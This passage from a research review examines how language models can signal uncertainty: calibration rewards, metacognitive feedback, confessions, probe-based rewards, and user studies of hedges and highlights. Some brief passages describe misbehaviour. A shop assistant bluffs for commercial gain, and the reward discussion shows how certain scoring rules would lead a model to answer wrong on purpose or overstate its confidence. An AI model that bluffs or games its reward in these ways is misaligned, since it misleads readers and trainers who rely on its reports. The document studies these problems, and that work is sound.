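The model's choice of *q* affects only the first term, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so stating the true chance gives the lowest average penalty. If 1961 has a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.3, 0.57 for stating 0.9 and 0.30 for stating 0.

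Squaring the distance is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance |*q* − *y*|, a model with a 0.3 chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.3 but only 0.30 for stating 0, so it would do best to claim that its answer was certainly wrong.

The reward for correctness is also essential. Without it, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd year and stating a confidence of 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model states that as its confidence, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true chance that it is correct. For 1961, the average reward is 0.09, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.

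Some other honest scoring rules can favour deliberately wrong answers. Under a logarithmic penalty, the model still scores best by stating its true chance of being right, but an honest answer with a 30% chance would earn an average of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0. The model would therefore do better to be wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. To prevent this, Damani and colleagues require a penalty with an upper limit.

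The Brier penalty also favours discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a model knows half of a set of dates for certain and has a 20% chance of getting each of the others right. If it stated a confidence of 0.6 for every date, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its average penalty would be 0.24. If it stated 1 for the dates it knows and 0.2 for the rest, its average penalty would be 0.08.

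All this describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with a set of paragraphs to read. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. The separate classifier in the table is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

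| Source of the confidence score | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Model trained with right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same model's token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
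| The same model with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Model trained with calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the percentages became almost perfectly calibrated with hardly any loss of accuracy. But they weren't especially good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC of 0.69 was just below the typical range for factual questions, and plain token probabilities from the other model did slightly better. On new subjects, the calibration reward gave the best AUROC in the table, but the calibration error was still large, at 0.21. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question on repeated attempts, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

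Asking a model to discuss its uncertainty improved calibration much less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues gave the right-or-wrong model the same instructions, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without the discussion, and used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249. That makes the method practical for a chat, although the percentage still comes after the answer.

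Calibration also improved in mathematics, where the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Before the reinforcement learning, briefly fine-tuning the model on written discussions of uncertainty raised the final AUROC in mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78. But this extra step reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model forgot some of what it had learned.

### Metacognitive feedback

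The Brier penalty compares the model's stated confidence with whether its answer is correct. Liu and colleagues instead train for faithful uncertainty and ask the model to judge its own performance. They call the method reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, after metacognition, the psychological term for monitoring one's own thinking. It has two stages, one for uncertainty expressed in numbers and one for uncertainty expressed in words.

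In the first stage, the model learns to put a confidence score after every sentence. For each training question:

1. The model writes a group of answers, with a score *c* for each sentence.
2. The system estimates the intrinsic confidence *g* in each sentence from how often the sampled answers contradict it.
3. Each answer gets a reward, mainly for agreement between *c* and *g*, with smaller parts for correctness, calibration and format. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and determines how strongly training reinforces it.
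4. The model predicts what share of its own scores are faithful. The system compares this prediction, *F*ₚ, with the actual share, *F*ₐ, which counts the sentences where *c* and *g* differ by less than a set margin.
5. If an answer is more faithful than the group's average, the system multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*, where *Z* = 1 − (*F*ₚ − *F*ₐ)².

Suppose an answer has four sentences and three of the scores are faithful, so *F*ₐ is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.75, *Z* is 1 and the system doubles the faithfulness advantage. If it predicts 0.25, *Z* is 0.75 and the system multiplies the advantage by 1.75. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so good self-judgement can't make up for poor scores.

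The model also helps to choose its training questions. It first answers candidate questions with ordinary hedges and rates from 0 to 100 how well its wording matched its confidence. Training then uses the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest, all from PopQA. For Qwen3-8B, this method gave a revised cMFG of 0.83 and an accuracy of 57%, compared with 0.76 and 23% when questions were chosen at random.

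In the second stage, a separate language model replaces the scores with suitable hedges. Developers can ask it for a different style without retraining the first model. Human judges preferred the results to the template hedges in at least 95% of comparisons, on criteria such as naturalness and helpfulness.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: revised cMFG | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: revised cMFG | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
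| No extra training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

These scores are averages over ten datasets. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to make them more faithful. Each of the two trained models did about equally well at every level of intrinsic confidence. A model that always expressed 50% confidence would do badly whenever it was very sure or very unsure.

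Liu and colleagues report that metacognitive feedback improves on standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure is for Qwen3-8B, which standard training left slightly worse than no training. It did well on PopQA (0.75) but poorly on HaluEval (0.20), a set of questions about hallucination. The improvement for Llama was 9%.

Some of the benefit may come from giving faithfulness more weight rather than from self-judgement. The multiplier is close to 2 unless the model misjudges itself badly, so it makes faithfulness count for much more among the better answers. A comparison with no multiplier can't separate the two effects, but the model's judgements of its own performance did improve during training.

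Both methods make small models state their confidence much more accurately. Liu and colleagues' method also gives scores sentence by sentence, so a reader can see roughly which parts are uncertain, but not, for example, which of two dates in the same sentence is doubtful.

### Confessions

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried having a model answer as usual and then write a "confession", a separate report that admits faults in the answer. The answer can stay fluent, and the reader or developer can consult the report.

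According to Yona and colleagues, this training did not carry over from safety violations to fabrications. A model trained with the calibration reward also reports after its answer, but it did learn to report some of its uncertainty about facts, even on subjects outside its training. This may be because Damani and colleagues specifically rewarded accurate reports about factual errors. Their AUROC of 0.68 on new subjects suggests that confessions of factual errors could be useful but would miss many of them.

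A confession, like any marker that follows the answer, may come too late for the reader. But software could hold back the answer until the confession is ready, or use the confession to colour the date.

### Reading the state or copying a style

A model could score well in training without using anything like its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. Hedging on that basis would often be right, but the model would also hedge on obscure dates it had learned well and sound sure of invented details about famous bridges.

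Some of the training results are hard to explain by a rule about rare names. After training only on PopQA, Liu and colleagues' models did just as well on mathematics, where rare names hardly matter. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times and weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence, which chose the right answer more often than a simple majority vote. All the votes concern the same question, so the stated confidence must depend on something beyond the question. It could still depend on features of the answer that an outside reader could also notice, such as messy reasoning.

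Yona and colleagues point to several tests that could be more decisive. One is concept injection, which Lindsey used in 2025. Researchers change the model's hidden states directly and check whether its reports change to match. To test an uncertainty marker, they could weaken the internal pattern that supports "1961" without changing the question about the bridge. The model should then start to hedge if the marker depends on its internal state, but not if the marker depends on the name in the question. Altering the features for known and unknown names instead might not separate these two cases, because a rule about rare names probably uses those features too.

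Comparing two models can test whether a model's uncertainty markers draw on private access to its own state. A second model sees the same questions and learns to predict when the first will be wrong or inconsistent. If its predictions are as good as the first model's own markers, the markers may contain nothing that an outsider couldn't work out. The test is most informative on questions where the two models' knowledge differs, such as questions about a bridge that only the first has read about.

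The classifier in Damani and colleagues' experiment is a rough version of this. On HotpotQA, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the model trained with the calibration reward, scoring 0.66 against 0.69. In mathematics, it did better, scoring 0.78 against 0.67. The model's own reports were clearly better only on new subjects. These results are at best weak evidence of private access, because the classifier started from the same base model and judged a different set of answers.

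A third approach, which Ackerman used in 2026, rewards a model for using its uncertainty to make decisions. In a simple game of this kind, the model could earn a point for a right answer, lose one for a wrong answer or pass the question to a partner who is right half the time. A model that can detect when it is guessing will score more by passing those questions, whereas sounding modest won't affect its score. A model could still gain some points by passing whenever it sees a rare name, so the game should include obscure questions that the model can answer and questions about famous subjects that ask for details it can't recall.

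### Using a probe as the reward

Developers can also tie training more directly to the model's internal state by using probes to supply the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B this way, using a version of the prompts that Obeso and colleagues wrote for their entity probes. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be fabricated. If that likelihood is high, the system prompts the model in a separate exchange to keep, retract or correct the claim.

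Two more probes score the model's reply, one for retractions and one for corrections. They were trained on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, with web search. A good retraction is also an uncertainty marker, since it identifies the doubtful claim and shows the reader that the model is unsure of it. The reward also depends on whether the reply is readable and on topic. Using probes cost about $3,800 in computing for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini every time.

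The complete system reduced fabrications by 58% when it generated 32 possible replies for each doubtful claim and used the one the probes rated best. For every 100 fabrications by the original model:

- The trained model avoided about 10 without any help from the probes.
- About 35 more disappeared because the system inserted retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the text more careful.
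- Retractions and corrections directly dealt with a further 13.

About 42 remained. The reduction of 10 didn't come from making fewer claims, since answers still contained about 63 on average. Even after training, most of the benefit depends on running the probes while people use the model. The same grader produced the training labels and evaluated the results, although Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand.

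Training a model on a probe's score could change what the probe measures, but apparently did not in this experiment. The reward probes identified good retractions and corrections about equally well from the hidden states of the trained model and the original. The fabrication probe, which was not part of the reward, also remained useful. With corrections inserted into the text, 85% of the claims it flagged were fabrications, and it caught 56% of all fabrications. Prasad and colleagues compared the reward probes using a single training run, and say that further optimisation could change the result. A developer who trained for longer would need freshly checked answers to find out whether the probes still worked.

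## How readers respond to a visible marker

Suppose one of these methods works and highlights "1961" in yellow. The reader might like the display, trust the product more, accept the date anyway, look it up, or print the right year in the leaflet. Most experiments on markers measure only some of these outcomes, and a change in one doesn't always bring a change in the others. A display can raise trust without making anyone check, and even when people check more, they may not get more answers right.

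### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured most of these outcomes in one experiment. They analysed results from 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a degree and none with a medical job. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from answers written by GPT-4o-mini. Four of the AI answers were wrong. Before deciding, people could open links in the AI answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

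Everyone saw the same text. One group of 48 saw it without any uncertainty information, and three other groups of 48 each saw a different display:

- **Per answer:** a red bar showed the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer.
- **Per reasoning step:** a diagram linked the main claim to arguments for and against it. Each had an uncertainty figure based on the model's own estimates.
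- **Per word:** the background of each word was a darker red the lower its token probability. People could hover over a word to see the figure, or raise a threshold so that only the most uncertain words stayed red.

If a word consisted of several tokens, the software averaged their log-probabilities.

In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without a marker.

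| Outcome | No marker | Per answer | Per step | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Reported relying on the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3%* | 63.5% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | No significant drop | 31.8%* | No significant drop |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant drop | 24.7%* | No significant drop |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
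| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Marking words made people agree with the AI more often, though a warning should make them agree less. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the two increases offset each other and accuracy stayed the same.

The word marks used raw token probabilities, a weak signal that often reflects a choice of wording. In Zhang and colleagues' example sentence about Marie Curie, even the correct word "physicist" gets a moderate uncertainty score. Post-trained models also tend to assign high probabilities to their errors, so some wrong answers may have looked sound because they had little red in them. The experiment shows how people respond to a current model's raw probabilities, but a reliable word-level marker might have a different effect.

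Another drawback of the diagram of reasoning steps was that people who saw it looked things up less, perhaps because examining the arguments felt like checking. But they didn't agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. They also still searched more than twice as often when the AI was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%). The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain because the paper gives an overall rate of 31.8% for this group, but rates of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which can't average to 31.8%.

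The three displays not only divided the answer more or less finely but also used different signals and looked quite different, so we can't tell whether the division into steps or the diagram itself discouraged checking. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design as realistic because, in practice, each level of detail requires its own method.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. A marker can show readers what to check, but the questions were hard enough that checking often didn't help. One participant reported verifying carefully by web search and feeling very confident, yet got only half the answers right.

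### Highlighting the right thing

In two other experiments, the benefit depended on what the software highlighted. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short coding tasks. Each task came with a solution, written by OpenAI's Codex model, that contained errors. Every programmer did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens whose probability was below 0.694, and one with highlights on the tokens a programmer would be most likely to change.

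To find those tokens, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to repair the same code, six for each task. The researchers highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same number of characters, 205 and 203, so any difference in their effect came from their placement.

| Outcome | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need changing |
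|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed by the final code | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that the programmer changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The probability highlights gave no benefit over plain code. They often fell on words such as "class" and "if", or on the name of a new variable, where the model could have continued in several acceptable ways. In a task to write a number in base 7, the model's only conceptual mistake was to add an extra "0" to every result. The second kind of highlight marked only that "0", while the probability highlights marked correct parts of the code.

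Programmers worked significantly faster with the better highlights than with the probability highlights, but the advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be chance (p = 0.145). The better highlights came from people who had already repaired the same code, so they were close to an answer key. They show what a very good signal might achieve, but a tool could not be relied on to do as well on code that nobody has yet repaired.

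Token probabilities worked much better in an experiment on shopping. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, 90 people used an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. Those with the language model took about half as long and did equally well on four routine comparisons. The fifth comparison involved a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, by giving the figure with the rear seats up. Only 47% of people with the language model chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable, so people with the language model apparently hadn't noticed the error.

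The second experiment added colour to a language model's output, but only to measurements. A number was red if its token probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. All 120 participants used the model, but one group saw both colours, one saw only the red, and one saw plain text. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 58% with both colours and 53% with red only.

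The improvement came mainly from people checking the answers. Of the people with plain text whose first query asked for the whole comparison, only 2 of 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question, whether the first answer was right or wrong. With coloured numbers, 5 of 24 asked one after a right answer and 15 of 31 after a wrong one.

Several things probably explain why the same kind of signal helped here and not with code or medical questions. A measurement is a fact, so colouring only measurements leaves out most of the uncertainty about wording. The researchers also made sure the signal was good by giving the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task, so low confidence usually coincided with an error. Checking was easy too, because a second query took seconds and returned the right number. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of the people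 who saw colours chose the wrong car.

### Hedges that readers act on

Hedges can change what readers do, but the exact wording matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that followed a given phrase:

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
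| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is 32 points. Models don't use hedges that precisely. Liu and Cohan found that the order of a model's hedges often changed from one subject to another, so readers may act on a distinction that means nothing in the model's output.

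In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, who adapted the study's measures, "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while a phrase like "there is uncertainty, but..." worked less well. An impersonal phrase may seem to describe the general state of knowledge. Someone who reads that there is uncertainty about when a bridge was built could conclude that historians disagree, when the uncertainty is only the model's.

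Readers can also miss a warning that is too polite. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had English, German and Chinese speakers rate the accuracy of a user's false statement before and after reading a model's reply. Each reply disagreed explicitly, disagreed indirectly, affirmed the user before disagreeing indirectly, or only affirmed the user. Most forms of disagreement did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. An indirect hedge could fail in the same way, although admitting a guess is different from correcting a user. If a model calls the bridge a fine example of its period and adds that accounts of its opening vary, many readers will probably still copy down the year it gives.

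*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. Readers' confidence was generally less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both differences shrank for all three models tested when the type of explanation, including its wording, depended on the model's confidence.

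The evidence that discrimination improved was very strong for two of the models (Bayes factors above 100) and moderate for the third (6.48). A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The researchers got these results by applying a selection rule to an experiment they had already run, so they did not test a live system that chose its wording this way. They also measured people's beliefs, not their actions. The results are still good evidence for faithful uncertainty, because readers' confidence became a better guide to which answers were right when the wording reflected the signal.

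### What "85% confident" means to people

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more precise than a hedge. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the cited source. Several moved between these meanings during a single interview.

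One interviewee thought a "very confident" answer was one the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. This interpretation is the most dangerous, because a model can be very confident in a date that nobody has checked. Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high", but the format people prefer isn't necessarily the one they understand.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering one of three questions: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of a blood pressure drug doctors recommend. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. In the wrong answer about the drug, the dose started at five times the correct one.

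One group saw only the answer. The others saw one of five indicators:

- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons along with a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful

The researchers varied the confidence level independently of whether the answer was right, so a high-confidence label was as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one. The experiment therefore shows how far a marker can shift opinion when it contains no information, but it can't show whether a reliable marker improves judgement.

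The confidence indicator shifted opinion slightly. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers with a high-confidence indicator averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence one averaged 3.62, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. The difference between right and wrong answers was practically the same, 3.77 against 3.62. So people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and an arbitrary indicator affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct.

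The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. Trust no longer differed between the types of indicator, but it now differed by 1.94 standard deviations between right and wrong answers. An estimate of whether an answer is right has little value to readers who have just been told, so this result doesn't show that markers are useless before then.

The confidence level did have a small effect on trust. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that people punish an error more harshly when the system presented it confidently, and suggest that developers lean towards caution. One interviewee expected to be "very mad" about a confident error and to stop using AI.

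But this penalty applies only when users discover the error. Before they learned the truth, people rated the confident-looking answers more favourably. On questions where users seldom find out, such as when an obscure bridge opened, a company may gain more from looking confident than it loses. The same incentive led the shop assistant in the Marketplace experiment to bluff, and a marker that honestly reported low confidence would work against that incentive.

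### Popular displays and useful ones

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of showing how well an answer agreed with a source, in two experiments with 208 people in total. The most popular design coloured the whole answer. In the first experiment, 104 IBM employees saw a source text, a question about which films Beyoncé had appeared in and with whom, and an answer that was about half wrong. The researchers wrote the answer and set the agreement scores by hand.

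They showed the scores in three ways, either for short terms or for whole phrases. One design coloured all the text on a scale from red to green, one coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5, and one added numbers and coloured underlines. In both experiments, people liked the full colouring of phrases best. They also found the answer easier to check with this design than with plain text.

Participants didn't have to find the errors, so we don't know whether the colours helped them do so. Displaying the scores made people trust the system more, although half of the answer was wrong. They may have valued a system that exposed its mistakes, which would be reasonable. Or the colours may have made the product look rigorous. A trust rating can't distinguish these two reactions.

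In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals edited scripts about climate change with an AI system that quoted research documents. Each person worked for 20 minutes with plain quotes and 20 minutes with quotes underlined in green, yellow or red, according to how closely they matched the source. The colours are based on a text comparison and do not measure the model's uncertainty.

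Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. People hovered over citations and quotes an average of 21.4 times, compared with 3.5, but 525 of the 555 hovers were on the new underlines. The other 30 were on the ordinary citation badges, about one per person, fewer than when people had only the badges. The increase therefore reflects interest in the underlines more than checking. People also opened source documents an average of 2.6 times, compared with 1.8, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

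The colours directed attention, since people hovered an average of 3.2 times over each low-confidence underline and 0.9 times over each high-confidence one. The coloured version also let people click a quote to jump to its place in the source, so not every difference between the versions came from colour.

The car experiment had the reverse result. The coloured numbers doubled accuracy on the difficult comparison but did not improve ratings. People rated their search experience 3.7 with both colours, 3.9 with red only and 4.2 with plain text. The rating differences may be due to chance, but a company that chose its display by user ratings would have had no reason to keep the colours.

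### Does unmarked text look checked?

If a display marks some claims as doubtful, readers may assume that the unmarked ones have passed a check. Warning labels on false news raise the same concern, since readers could think an unlabelled story has been approved. For a language model, this would matter most when the model is confidently wrong, because a marker based on uncertainty would not appear on those errors.

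The coding experiment provides the most direct behavioural evidence. Programmers left 79.3% of the model's tokens unchanged when nothing was highlighted. When the tokens most likely to need changing were highlighted, they left 87.1% of the other tokens unchanged, a significant increase. The highlights made people edit the unmarked code less, which was mostly sensible because the highlights covered most of the errors and the unmarked code was mostly right. If a signal missed many errors, the same habit would leave those errors in place.

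The base 7 task contains a small example of the danger. If a programmer deletes the highlighted "0", the code passes every test provided, but it still fails in one special case that the tests don't cover and the highlighting doesn't flag.

In the car experiment, people who saw only red numbers did nearly as well as those who also saw green ones. This suggests that unmarked numbers didn't look untrustworthy or confusing, since the red-only group should then have done worse. But the experiment hardly tested what people do with an unmarked number that is wrong, because it was set up so that errors would usually be red.

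The medical experiment included wrong answers with weak marks, and people agreed with wrong answers more often when they saw word-level uncertainty. Relief at seeing so little red would explain this, but Villavicencio and colleagues did not test that explanation. Xu and colleagues checked only the yellow and red quotes by hand, so they did not measure how many errors had a green underline.

A direct test would compare three groups who read the same wrong date, unmarked. One group would see no markers, one would see markers on other claims, and one would see those same markers with a notice that, say, one unmarked claim in eight is wrong. If the second group believed the date more than the first, the markers would have created false reassurance, and comparing the third group with the second would show whether the notice removes it.

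People in the study by Do and colleagues preferred having every claim coloured, which would avoid unmarked text. But a confident error would then be green, which looks even more like approval than plain type does. A label such as "the model answers this consistently" would describe the signal more accurately than "high confidence", and might be harder to mistake for "checked".

### Will people tune out false alarms?

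If a marker on a fairly accurate model separated right claims from wrong ones about as well as Yona and colleagues found typical, it would flag many more right claims than wrong ones. People who keep finding flagged dates correct may stop looking them up. Engineers and doctors call this problem alarm fatigue when it happens with other alarms.

None of the experiments on language models described here lasted long enough to measure fatigue, which should develop over weeks as people learn how often the marker is right. The car experiment had three comparisons, the medical one had eight questions, and each person in the largest experiment saw one screenshot.

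The short experiments suggest that people quickly notice how good a marker is. Some participants in the medical study found that the AI's certainty didn't match the quality of its answers, and became less willing to base decisions on it. Programmers rated the probability highlights 2.9 out of 7 for usefulness after one task. The script editor, by contrast, put red or yellow underlines on only 84 of 1,340 quotes, and 79 of those 84 were wrong. People hovered over these underlines more often than over the green ones. A marker that is rare and nearly always right probably has the best chance of keeping people's attention. Such a marker can be made by comparing quotes with their sources, but not yet from a model's own uncertainty.

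False alarms can also do harm before readers tire of them. According to Warren and colleagues, Bo and colleagues found in 2025 that highlighting uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone who rejects a correct date for a leaflet loses a few minutes searching, but rejecting a correct drug dose could delay treatment.

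### Markers in products

OpenAI's playground, a web page where developers try out models, had an option to colour individual tokens by probability (Vasconcelos et al., 2023). This may suit someone investigating how a model works, who knows that a low probability can reflect the choice of wording, but the same kind of signal did not help the programmers.

Such a display also requires a model that makes its token probabilities available. When Spatharioti and colleagues added colours to their search tool in 2023, they had to switch from GPT-3.5 back to the older GPT-3, because GPT-3.5 did not then supply them. Developers could get them for GPT-3.5 by the following year, but until then a product built on the display would have had to drop it or use an older model.

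Microsoft's design guidance, *Uncertainty highlighting*, presents the coloured numbers from the car experiment as a way to make clear how well a system works. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and recommends testing them with the system's actual users. The later medical experiment supports that warning, since word-level colours increased agreement with wrong answers.

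Mainstream chatbots have mostly used general warnings and source links instead of uncertainty markers. Villavicencio and colleagues describe warnings that the system can make mistakes as ubiquitous on the major platforms, and Warren and colleagues note that source links have become common in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A general warning doesn't identify which claim to check. A link helps with a particular claim, but only if the reader opens it and the source supports the claim. Some interviewees had followed links from a chatbot to pages that didn't exist.

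People do seem to want something more specific. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health or medical advice, and 59% said the same of everyday matters such as recipes. Only 10% thought chatbots provide very much information for judging whether to trust an answer. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways to check an answer, much less common than looking for information elsewhere. People may be more likely to use a marker that appears without their asking, but their habits suggest they would rather have evidence than a model's rating of its own confidence.
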